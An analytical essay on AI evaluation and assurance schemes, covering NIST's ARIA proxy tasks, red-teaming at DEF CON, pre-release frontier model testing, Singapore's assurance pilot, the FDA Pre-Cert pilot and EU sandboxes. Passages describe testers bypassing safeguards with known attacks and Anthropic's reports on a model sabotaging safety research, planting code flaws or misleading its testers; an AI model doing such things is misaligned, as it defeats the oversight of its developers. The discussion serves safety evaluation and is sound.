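A proxy task is a harmless task tested in place of a dangerous one it is meant to resemble. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for using proxies. They make an evaluation reusable for years, they can stand in for things NIST cannot test directly, and their lessons may apply in other settings. For example, NIST will not run evaluations on real people's personal data, but it can test whether a chatbot filters out information about fictional characters. This removes the real personal data (the "what" of the risk) while keeping the way a person goes about getting it (the "how").

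Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the pilot team had also chosen such everyday subjects because their impacts could occur in many sectors. A test built around one hospital's records would have been more realistic but less useful to a bank.

These are good reasons to begin with proxies, and testing with real secrets could itself cause a leak. But the spoiler has to stand in for far more dangerous information. In June 2024, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues' *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* used it to represent easier access to information on "dangerous biological materials". Reva Schwartz, who led the programme, spoke of "dangerous or classified information" in AFCEA's *On Point* (2024).

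In its August 2024 plan, NIST states that ARIA is for research, not oversight or certification, and promises that tools built from "validated proxies" can be applied to similar real situations. But all three tasks in the pilot were proxies. Overlap requires that every kind of case of interest have some chance of entering the study. The pilot lacked overlap because it included no real secrets, so NIST could not use it to validate spoilers as a substitute for them.

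### From a spoiler to a dangerous secret

The argument for using a plot twist as a proxy for a dangerous fact is that a model may have learned both, its developer wants it to withhold both, and people try to get both by asking questions. A chatbot that can withhold the twist should therefore be able to withhold the dangerous fact too.

A spoiler is a much better proxy for personal data than for dangerous biological knowledge. A plot twist, like a home address or a password, fits into one sentence, which a filter either blocks or lets through. Dangerous technical knowledge may consist of many steps, most of them in textbooks, and the help that matters may be putting them in order or correcting a mistake. A chatbot that blocks one forbidden sentence has not shown that it would notice when a long series of individually harmless answers adds up to something harmful.

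Developers may also build safeguards differently for different risks. The ARIA participants tuned their chatbots to NIST's list of permitted and prohibited outputs. A company worried about weapons may train its underlying model to refuse and add separate filters that screen the conversation. A chatbot could therefore reveal the endings of TV series but refuse to discuss pathogens, or withhold the endings but discuss pathogens.

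The DEF CON results suggest that such differences are common. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic, 61% for false geography and more than half for the hidden credit card number, but 24% for claims that one group of people is worth less than another and 20% for excuses for human rights violations. Contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so these are not failure rates per attempt, and some challenges were easier to judge than others. Even so, the figures all came from the same group of models, and the rate for faulty arithmetic would have been a poor predictor of the rate for excusing human rights violations.

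Testers also have less reason to persist with a sitcom than an attacker has with a real secret, and persistence matters. Suppose that each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting past a safeguard, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, a volunteer who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 5,000 times has a chance of more than 99%. A test in which most people give up after ten attempts will therefore make the safeguard look far safer than it is. Real attackers do better than this calculation suggests because they learn from their failures, and they can also automate their attempts.

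The right measure for a test depends on how much harm a leak would do. If a chatbot spoils one television series in a hundred, its developer can reasonably report a leak rate of 1% and try to reduce it. With a dangerous secret, the first leak may be the only one that matters, because whoever obtains the secret can copy it. The test should therefore estimate the chance that a determined group obtains the secret even once. An average over testers, of the kind that feeds into NIST's scores, does not measure that chance. It also treats excessive caution and disclosure as similar failures, which is reasonable for television spoilers but not for information about weapons.

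An evaluator must also be able to recognise a leak. Anyone who has seen the series can confirm a spoiler, but only a specialist can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and a confident wrong answer may look just as alarming as a right one. The DEF CON judges disagreed on the much simpler question of whether a chatbot that valued doctors above other professions had called some people less valuable than others.

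A good score on spoilers gives almost no assurance about dangerous science, and a bad one does not prove much either. Spoiler scores are more informative about a business chatbot told to keep prices or customer records private, because the secret is short and the safeguard is similar. Much of the testing method should carry over as well, including the comparison between scripted prompts, attacks and ordinary use. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) lists generalising to other real-world settings among the things that risk measurement has to consider, and whether spoiler results do so is still an open question.

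Of ARIA's other two tasks, Pathfinder comes closer to its target. A chatbot that invents a ferry route has made the kind of confident false statement that the task was about, so only the stakes differ. Meal Planner is further from its target, harmful bias. The user tells the chatbot about a nut allergy, whereas a biased system may treat people worse because of something they never mentioned, such as their dialect. According to the June draft, the task represented worse performance for some groups or for languages other than English, but the whole pilot was in English.

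### Closer proxies

NIST could test how well spoilers work as a proxy without endangering anyone. It could ask the same red-teamers to extract two kinds of secret from the same chatbot, a plot twist and an invented medical record or company formula. If the attacks that exposed one usually exposed the other, that would be some evidence for the proxy. The hidden credit card number at DEF CON was a step toward such a test.

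Singapore has moved further. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, began in 2024 with a red-teaming challenge on bias and stereotypes in several Asian languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the 2026 challenge, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in the kinds of AI applications that might have them.

NIST had planned its first full ARIA evaluation for spring 2025 and expected eventually to have hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers. Its later publications focus more on helping others run evaluations. In August 2026 it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. On 18 September NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*,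 which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

Letting organisations choose their own proxies could bring the tests closer to real risks, since a hospital knows better than NIST what its chatbot must never reveal. But it also lets the hospital decide how hard its test is, so an organisation that wants a reassuring result can choose an easy proxy and still follow a recognised method.

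### Tests of the most capable models

The pattern is partly reversed for the most capable models, known as frontier models. Testers start from the worst outcomes and ask whether the model could contribute to them. Schwartz told AFCEA in 2024 that ARIA's results would inform the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, were already preparing to test directly for dangerous abilities.

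In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known attacks.

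That result is direct evidence about dangerous requests, which no number of spoilers could provide. But tests of this kind also use proxies. Evaluators set a model biology questions or have it attack a practice computer network, because they won't build a pathogen to check whether the instructions work. A high score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory with its help.

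Participation is also selective, though in a different way from ARIA. The 2024 agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to block a release. An October 2023 executive order had required developers of the most advanced systems to run red-teaming tests and report the results to the government before release, as The Washington Post noted, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer can therefore decline a test if it keeps its model on its own servers, but it cannot keep testers out if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. In 2025, for example, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the company to volunteer.

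Tests before release can also miss how a company uses a model internally. Staff may use a new model for months before the public sees it, and they may give it access to code, research and other models. If the company never releases the model, an agreement tied to public release may never apply. This matters most for loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. A model has the best opportunity to act this way when it has access to the company's own systems.

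Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether one model, Claude Opus 4, might misuse its access on its own initiative in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting flaws in code. The report covered use inside Anthropic and by customers. It based a structured argument on tests for hidden goals, limits on what the model could do without being noticed, and the monitoring in place. A separate team at Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed.

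Claude Opus 4 was an easy case, and Anthropic chose it partly for that reason. The model had been on sale for months, and Anthropic did not believe it was capable enough for company policy to require such an argument. The pilot therefore tested whether a developer could write a report of this kind and whether outsiders could criticise it usefully. It could not show how the process would work if the reviewers disagreed with the company and a launch depended on the outcome of the review.

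In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it was finding it difficult to rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It used the same method and again judged the risk to be very low. But the argument for low risk becomes harder to make as models improve. An evaluator can show fairly convincingly that a weak model cannot sabotage its developer's work unnoticed. For a strong model, the argument depends more on monitoring and on evidence about what the model is inclined to do, and a capable model that wanted to mislead its testers could distort that evidence.

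## Who joins voluntary assurance schemes?

Anthropic chose which model to submit to outside review. A company that joins a voluntary assurance scheme makes a similar choice, and often also decides which risks the testers examine. A pilot run by the US medical regulator suggests that careful firms join and careless ones stay away, but in the American chemical industry the heavier polluters were more likely to join.

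### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the entry rules. The application had to use a large language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and it had to be live or intended to go live. A firm other than the builder or deployer had to test it. The tests had to be technical and cover the application itself, so a review of company procedures or a test of the underlying model alone would not qualify.

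These rules made the pilot more demanding than Spain's sandbox in one respect, since Spain's providers assessed themselves. But no rule concerned how much harm an application could do, and most participants brought tools for their own staff. Twelve of the 17 applications had internal users, such as bank employees drafting emails to wealthy clients or engineers rewriting code, and the other five served customers or the public. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop, meaning a person who routinely checks the output or acts on it. The pilot's tests focused mainly on the software, so they showed little about how well those people catch its errors.

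About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. The rest came from other rich economies: Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) argues that this is typical of AI assurance, which people in advanced economies have developed mainly for themselves, with tests that reflect the risks and norms they know best. One participant, Fourtitude, was a partial exception. It had its customer service chatbot tested for content that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia, where its clients include public bodies.

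Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the pairs then chose some of them to test. Deployers named inaccuracy in 15 of the 17 cases. They named unsafe content in nine, and breaches of the regulations or internal rules for a particular use also in nine. Unfair bias came up in five, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data in only three each. The pairs left some high-priority risks untested, partly because they had little time. That is understandable in a short pilot, but it makes it easy for a deployer to avoid the test it is most likely to fail.

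Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Tests on this scale will usually miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 92,000 independent prompts to catch it with 99.99% confidence. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

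The report's main findings concern how to test. Deciding what to test was harder than running the tests, because people disagree about what makes a good summary or answer. Finding realistic test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Most testers used a language model to judge the application's output, and the report recommends checking the model's judgments against those of human experts. It also recommends testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

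IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which would otherwise have worried about a regulator reading a list of their failures. It also means the pilot produced no public figures on how often the applications failed or how many faults the testers missed.

### An airport chatbot and a hospital tool

Shameek Kundu, the foundation's executive director, said that the stakes are much higher in real-life uses than in chatbots and personal productivity tools (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*). The pilot's cases covered much of that range.

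AskMax, a virtual concierge for Changi Airport, was among the lowest-risk deployments, since a wrong answer may send a traveller to the wrong terminal. Two firms tested it. PRISM Eval attacked it with automatically generated conversations to see if it would produce unsafe content in any of six areas. Guardrails AI simulated questions from different types of traveller to check for made-up answers, toxic language and needless refusals. One measure was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

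The tool that could do the most harm was probably one at Changi General Hospital, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). It reads the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends a follow-up schedule based on American guidelines. If it misses a polyp in the reports, the patient may come back years too late. The hospital hoped eventually to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary.

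The testing firm, SoftServe, compared the tool's output with answers that the hospital's experts had prepared for about 100 past reports. It checked the extracted facts separately from the recommendation. Sometimes the tool got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because another fact about the same patient led to the same schedule. Checking only the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same misreading could harm a patient with different results.

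The work took about 30 hours, and the accuracy figures are confidential. The case study acknowledges that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports and gives 1,000 as the number needed to predict accuracy in practice.

The airport chatbot received far more testing than the hospital tool. Its tester, PRISM Eval, was one of only two in the pilot to run tens of thousands of test cases or more. The difference is largely due to how hard the test cases are to produce. Software can generate travellers' questions by the thousand, but a doctor has to supply the right answer for each medical report, and SoftServe could not generate realistic artificial reports in the time available. So a high-risk use may be tested less than a low-risk one even after it enters a pilot.

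Besides severity, the risk of deliberate attack can make a case hard. CheckMate, which helps the public identify scams, had to consider fraudsters who might trick it into labelling a fraudulent message as genuine. Its tester, Advai, knew how each step of the application passed work to the next and used that knowledge to refine its attacks. CheckMate volunteered for this test, and few companies that expect attackers would gain from refusing one, as long as the results stay private.

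### The successor sandbox

Singapore announced a permanent successor on 7 July 2025. According to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025), the successor would cover new kinds of application, such as AI agents, and new risks, such as data leaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

The biggest change is that AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) also requires each application to add something new to what the organisers already know. An agent would qualify, as might an application from an industry absent from the pilot, one with an untested type of risk, or one tested on a larger scale. This rule stops the sandbox from filling up with similar internal chatbots, but it can still admit new uses that are harmless.

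By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total matches the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026), which lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Three of the 2026 cases came from organisations that had also been in the pilot: the hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS.

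The descriptions of two of the 13 newer cases mention agents, one that helps companies hire and one that does accounting. The pilot already had three applications in which a language model directed a series of steps, so there is little sign yet that agents have become more common in the programme. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent can reach the right result after doing something unacceptable, such as opening files it had no reason to open. The pilot's advice to look at intermediate steps therefore matters more for agents, and its report calls such testing necessary for them.

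The newer group does include some high-risk uses. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. The company MangaChat entered a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people. A wrong dose or a bad reply to a distressed child could do serious harm within minutes, so these cases count against the claim that volunteers enter only low-risk ones.

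The oversight is still light. Only the deployer and the tester see the results unless one of them asks to share them. Other Singapore regulators may observe unless a participant objects. No regulator is expected to certify the tested applications.

### The FDA's nine companies

None of Singapore's published entry rules required a company to have a good record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made a good record one of its criteria when it tested a new way of overseeing medical software between 2017 and 2022.

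The FDA usually reviews each device before it goes on sale, which suits software badly because developers update it so often. Under precertification, the agency would first appraise the company that made the software. A company with good systems for designing, testing and monitoring its products could then submit less information about each one, and might skip review for some altogether. *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), the FDA notice that launched the pilot, described a programme for companies that design software to a high standard.

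By September 2017, 103 companies had applied to the FDA's pre-certification pilot, the agency's commissioner said in Healthcare IT News' *FDA announces pre-certification pilot program for Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Verily and others*. The FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. In its announcement, it said it had considered company size, clinical area, the risk of the product and a "demonstrated record of quality and organizational excellence". The group was varied in some ways, with start-ups and very large companies, and makers of both high-risk and low-risk devices.

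The FDA's pilot was supposed to find out whether an appraisal could identify companies that reliably make safe software. To test that, the agency also needed some companies that don't, for comparison. It had reason to avoid such companies, because it was considering whether to relax its checks on participants, but leaving them out meant it had no comparison.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, describes other obstacles. The pilot had only nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organisations. The FDA said in 2018 that it would admit more companies by the end of that year, but it dropped the plan, as RAPS's *HHS floats digital health PreCert approach* reported.

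The FDA also limited the formal part of the pilot to devices in its De Novo process, the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The pilot's nine companies produced few of these. The agency did not want to settle on a design too soon, so its early appraisals had no fixed criteria, which made them too vague to support decisions about products. Companies also supplied different kinds of information, which the agency struggled to combine into one repeatable method.

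The FDA also could not require participants to provide anything that the law did not already require. If it approved a device through De Novo with special conditions for the pilot, those conditions would also apply to every later device that was substantially equivalent, including devices from companies that had never been appraised. So the agency could not test its approach on a broad sample or limit the consequences to participants. It concluded that precertification was not practical under its existing powers and would require new legislation from Congress. At least one expert had warned about this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

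The pilot showed that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA considered device-by-device review especially valuable for higher-risk and novel products, and it was not yet ready to say even which low-risk devices could go on sale based on an appraisal alone. The agency had chosen the companies partly for being good, and it learned from them that a good company can still make a dangerous product.

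### When the heavier polluters joined

The FDA's group looked safe because of the participants the agency chose. Most voluntary schemes do less screening. The evidence on who joins them comes mainly from environmental programmes, which are older than AI assurance.

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, because the public did not distinguish much between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash, who studied such codes across several industries, found that trade associations adopt them where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself.

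Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not done so by the time King and Lenox examined the programme's first years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

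They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity. They took the weights from the amounts that oblige a company to take emergency action after an accidental spill:

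weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger emergency action)

The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year, the researchers therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level:

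relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

They put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. Then they estimated how each company characteristic affected the chance of membership, holding the others constant. Companies were more likely to belong if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, had well-known names, were in dirtier sectors, or polluted more than others of their size and sector.

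King and Lenox also found no evidence that members cleaned up faster after joining. In their simpler analysis, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The evidence that membership did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

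The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for companies outside it, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The code covered more than emissions, so members may have improved in other areas, such as emergency planning.

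Still, the result counts against the assumption that volunteers are the best performers. A heavy polluter had more to gain from membership because it could learn basic improvements that cleaner companies had already made and, after an accident, cite the code as evidence that it had not been negligent. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants most likely to cause the losses it is supposed to prevent. This differs from moral hazard, in which members take less care once membership protects them.

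### What decides who joins

The reputation gained from joining a voluntary assurance scheme attracts careful companies that want customers to be able to tell them apart from careless rivals, but also careless companies that want to look careful. Which of them join depends on how much harder it is for the careless companies to get in and stay in.

Entry standards can make it much harder for careless companies to join. A company with a history of defective software could not easily have shown the FDA a record of quality. But a standard works only if someone checks that companies meet it. If companies assess themselves, a careless company can fill in the same form just as easily as a careful one, and has more to gain from doing so. Sanctions matter mostly after entry, because a company that faces no penalty can join in good faith and then cut its safety budget.

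The American nuclear industry had all of this to some degree. Joseph Rees studied its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute had advantages the chemical industry lacked. It dealt with few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator that could close plants backed it. Twice the institute passed its findings on a plant to that regulator, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

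Responsible Care later moved towards outside verification too. King writes in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox contributed directly to improving the programme.

Both kinds of selection limit what a pilot can teach a regulator. Strict entry standards, like Utah's, keep badly run companies out. Loose standards may let them in, but without verification the scheme's operators have no way to detect their failures. A regulator would learn most by admitting companies with poor records and checking them closely, but a company with something to hide has little reason to volunteer.

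Singapore's pilot falls in between. An outside firm had to run the tests, so participants could not just declare themselves safe. But a company that did badly risked little, because nobody else would see the results and it could still appear in a published case study. Both good and bad performers could therefore have wanted to join. Nobody can tell which kind did, because there are no public results for comparing participants with companies that stayed out. King and Lenox could answer the question for the chemical industry only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, and it would be very difficult in AI today.

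### Accrediting the testers

Singapore's newest voluntary scheme applies to firms that test AI systems, several of which had asked for it. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, a summary of what pilot participants wanted, the testing firm Resaro called for formal accreditation of vendors and their methods. On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which is meant to recognise competent outside testers.

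The announcement named six interested firms, all of which had tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. It did not name Guardrails AI, AIQURIS or Dynamo AI, which also tested applications in the 2026 group, or PRISM Eval, which had run thorough attacks on the airport chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation presents the six as examples, so the others may also have been interested. Expressing interest is not the same as being accredited, and a firm's absence from the list is not evidence about its quality.

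The chemical industry's experience suggests that weak testers will want the programme's label at least as much as strong ones, since an accredited firm can expect more business. The programme promises to recognise firms with proven technical capabilities, which is a good entry standard if the accreditor checks it by examining applicants' work. For example, it could plant faults, as a regulator might in a sandbox, and count how many each applicant finds. If it relied on documents and interviews, a weak tester with good paperwork could pass.

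Sanctions may be harder to get right. A deployer chooses its own tester and may pay the fee, so a tester that finds too many faults could lose clients to a more lenient one. The May announcement does not mention a penalty for an accredited firm that passes a dangerous product. Without one, deployers that want an easy test could choose the most lenient accredited firm. Deployers could also still skip testing altogether, since the scheme is voluntary.

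## Why do the hardest cases stay out?

An AI company can usually test its product without joining a pilot, so the pilot has to offer it something worth the trouble. The organisers then choose among the applicants, and they have their own reasons to prefer some cases. Ethical concerns and secrecy rule out other cases that both sides might have accepted.

### The firm's choice

A firm that follows its own interests joins a pilot if

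guidance + credibility + funding > disclosure + delay + expected liability

Each term measures, in money, only the difference that joining makes. Guidance is what the firm saves on legal advice and by avoiding mistakes. Disclosure is the cost of letting an authority see the product's faults and trade secrets, and delay is the income the firm loses while the test runs. Expected liability is the chance of harming someone multiplied by the damages.

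Suppose two firms are considering the same sandbox. One makes software that plans shop workers' shifts, and the other makes software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Each has a 1% chance of harming someone in a live test, but the damages would be €500,000 for the first and €20 million for the second.

| | Shift planning | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, credibility and funding | €200,000 | €200,000 |
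| Disclosure and delay | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected liability | €5,000 | €200,000 |
| Net value of joining | €95,000 | −€100,000 |

The emergency-call firm declines to join the sandbox, although its product is no more likely to fail. If most firms faced a similar calculation, the sandbox would fill with products whose failures would cost little.

The example assumes that both firms benefit equally, but guidance may be worth much more to the emergency-call firm, which would join if its total benefit exceeded €300,000. The heavy polluters that joined Responsible Care also seem to have had more to gain than cleaner companies. Risky firms would therefore be expected to stay away only where the costs of joining rise faster with risk than the benefits do.

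Liability also matters less than it appears in the table if the firm would run the same live test anyway, because it would be liable for the harm with or without the sandbox. Liability mainly deters firms that would otherwise test in a laboratory or not test at all.

### How EU law changes the sum

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities cannot fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to its agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them helped to supervise the system and gave guidance. Ahern points out that a protected firm can still be found to have broken the law.

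The protection does little for a firm that could test in its own laboratory. Article 2 of the Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A firm that stays in the laboratory therefore has few duties it could be fined for breaching under the Act.

Participants remain liable for any damage their experiments do to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, published in May 2026, notes criticism that this liability could deter developers. But without it, an injured person would bear the losses from an experiment that a company ran for its own benefit.

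Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance, as the UK did for automated vehicles in 2018. Victims would then be more likely to be paid, but the requirement might not attract riskier firms. To cover a 1% chance of a €20 million claim, an insurer has to charge at least €200,000 on average, the same cost that kept the emergency-call firm out. Insurance would help a firm that fears ruin more than a predictable expense. It could deter a small firm with assets of €1 million, which can't lose much more than that in court but would have to pay a premium based on the full €20 million. To bring in such firms, a government might have to pay part of the premium.

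The authority can also suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that the firm cannot adequately reduce. It must then inform the AI Office, the EU body that helps to enforce the Act. The power to suspend tests is a sensible protection for the public, but it is most likely to be used on the most dangerous products, so it discourages their makers the most from joining.

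A firm that finishes the programme can get written proof of what it did and an exit report on the results. Other authorities must take these documents into account and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". However, the firm does not get a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A firm gets that presumption by following harmonised standards, where they exist.

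According to Ahern, some scholars want to link the exit report more closely to a simpler conformity assessment, because participants may otherwise do the same work twice. Others worry that an official endorsement would make a product look safer than it is. A presumption of conformity would make joining more attractive to every firm, including those that mainly want the endorsement. In some places, firms already gain less credibility from taking part. Austrian law forbids companies to present sandbox participation as a "seal of approval", as Daniela Birnbauer, a lawyer in Vienna, says in Hodge (2026), *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, an article for the International Bar Association.

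The European Commission's draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes, released for consultation in December 2025, would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modification, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. A hiring tool that thousands of employers already use could not enter unless its maker changed it substantially. The draft would therefore keep out many of the systems whose failures could affect the most people. Larger companies might also have to pay fees, while small ones would enter free.

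### Fear of what regulators will find

Ahern argues that firms may hesitate to let regulators inspect their systems because the regulators may object to what they find. A firm far from complying with the law would expose its faults to the authorities that can act on them. Firms may also be reluctant to share algorithms and trade secrets with officials who deal with their competitors. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising to keep such information permanently confidential.

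This reasoning is plausible, but Ahern analysed the law, research on financial sandboxes and governments' published plans, and did not survey firms that had stayed away. Lawyers Hodge interviewed describe similar worries. Nathalie Moreno of the firm Kennedys says that some leadership teams fear creating "discoverable records", which an opponent could obtain in a later lawsuit. Tina Herbing, a lawyer in Copenhagen, expects some organisations to decline because they don't want possible compliance problems examined closely. These lawyers are well placed to hear such concerns, but they don't say how many clients declined for this reason.

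The fear should be strongest where authorities are unlikely to inspect a firm that stays out. Suppose a product has a fault that would cost €1 million to fix once an authority knew about it. If the authority has a 60% chance of finding the fault in a sandbox and a 5% chance otherwise, joining raises the firm's expected cost by €550,000. If the chance outside the sandbox rose to 50%, joining would add only €100,000. A late discovery may also cost more than an early one, which would make the sandbox more attractive.

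The chance of discovery outside a pilot is probably low at present. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their supervision, and the main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect in August 2026.

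Spain's sandbox and the AI Airlock both had several applicants for each place, so fear of scrutiny has not left the pilots short of applicants. But we can't tell from those numbers whether the firms with the most to hide applied. An authority could test whether fear of discovery keeps such firms away by promising a randomly chosen half of the firms it invites that enforcement staff will see its findings only if there is an immediate danger. If it does, more firms with serious faults should apply from that half than from the other.

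A firm that tests on real people outside the sandbox still faces some oversight. Ahern describes this alternative as independent and unsupervised, but Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the firm to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority can inspect the test without warning, but if it does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. An authority with too few staff could therefore let a dangerous test go ahead by not answering.

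Large companies may stay away for the less suspicious reason that they have their own lawyers and testers, and so gain less from free guidance. Birnbauer says that well-resourced companies may prefer to seek authorisation directly, and Ahern reports similar anecdotal evidence from people who advise firms on the Act. This would explain why sandboxes contain few large providers, but so would organisers' preference for small firms, and the lists of participants aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

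### Allen's missing firms

Allen argues that what regulators can learn from a sandbox is "skewed from the start" because firms choose whether to apply. In her account, a firm whose product complies with the law does not need a sandbox, and a firm that thinks the law does not apply to it will not ask for one. The regulator therefore sees only the firms in between, which accept that the law applies but need help meeting it or an exemption from it.

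Allen's premise about compliant firms fits finance better than it fits AI at present. Many financial sandboxes could relax rules, which doesn't help a firm that already follows them. Molly Su, a lawyer in Shanghai, gives Hodge similar advice, saying that a product that operates within a clear legal framework probably does not need a sandbox. But the AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer guidance. Most technical standards are unfinished and few firms can yet be sure that they comply, so a careful firm may join to check its reading of the law. Spain's selection criteria also rewarded good documentation, which is easier for a firm that is close to complying. Allen's premise should fit AI better once firms can rely on a complete set of standards.

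Her premise is more plausible for firms that deny that the law applies, because asking to join a sandbox would weaken their legal argument. The makers of general chatbots are an example, and the UK's mental health Airlock could miss them.

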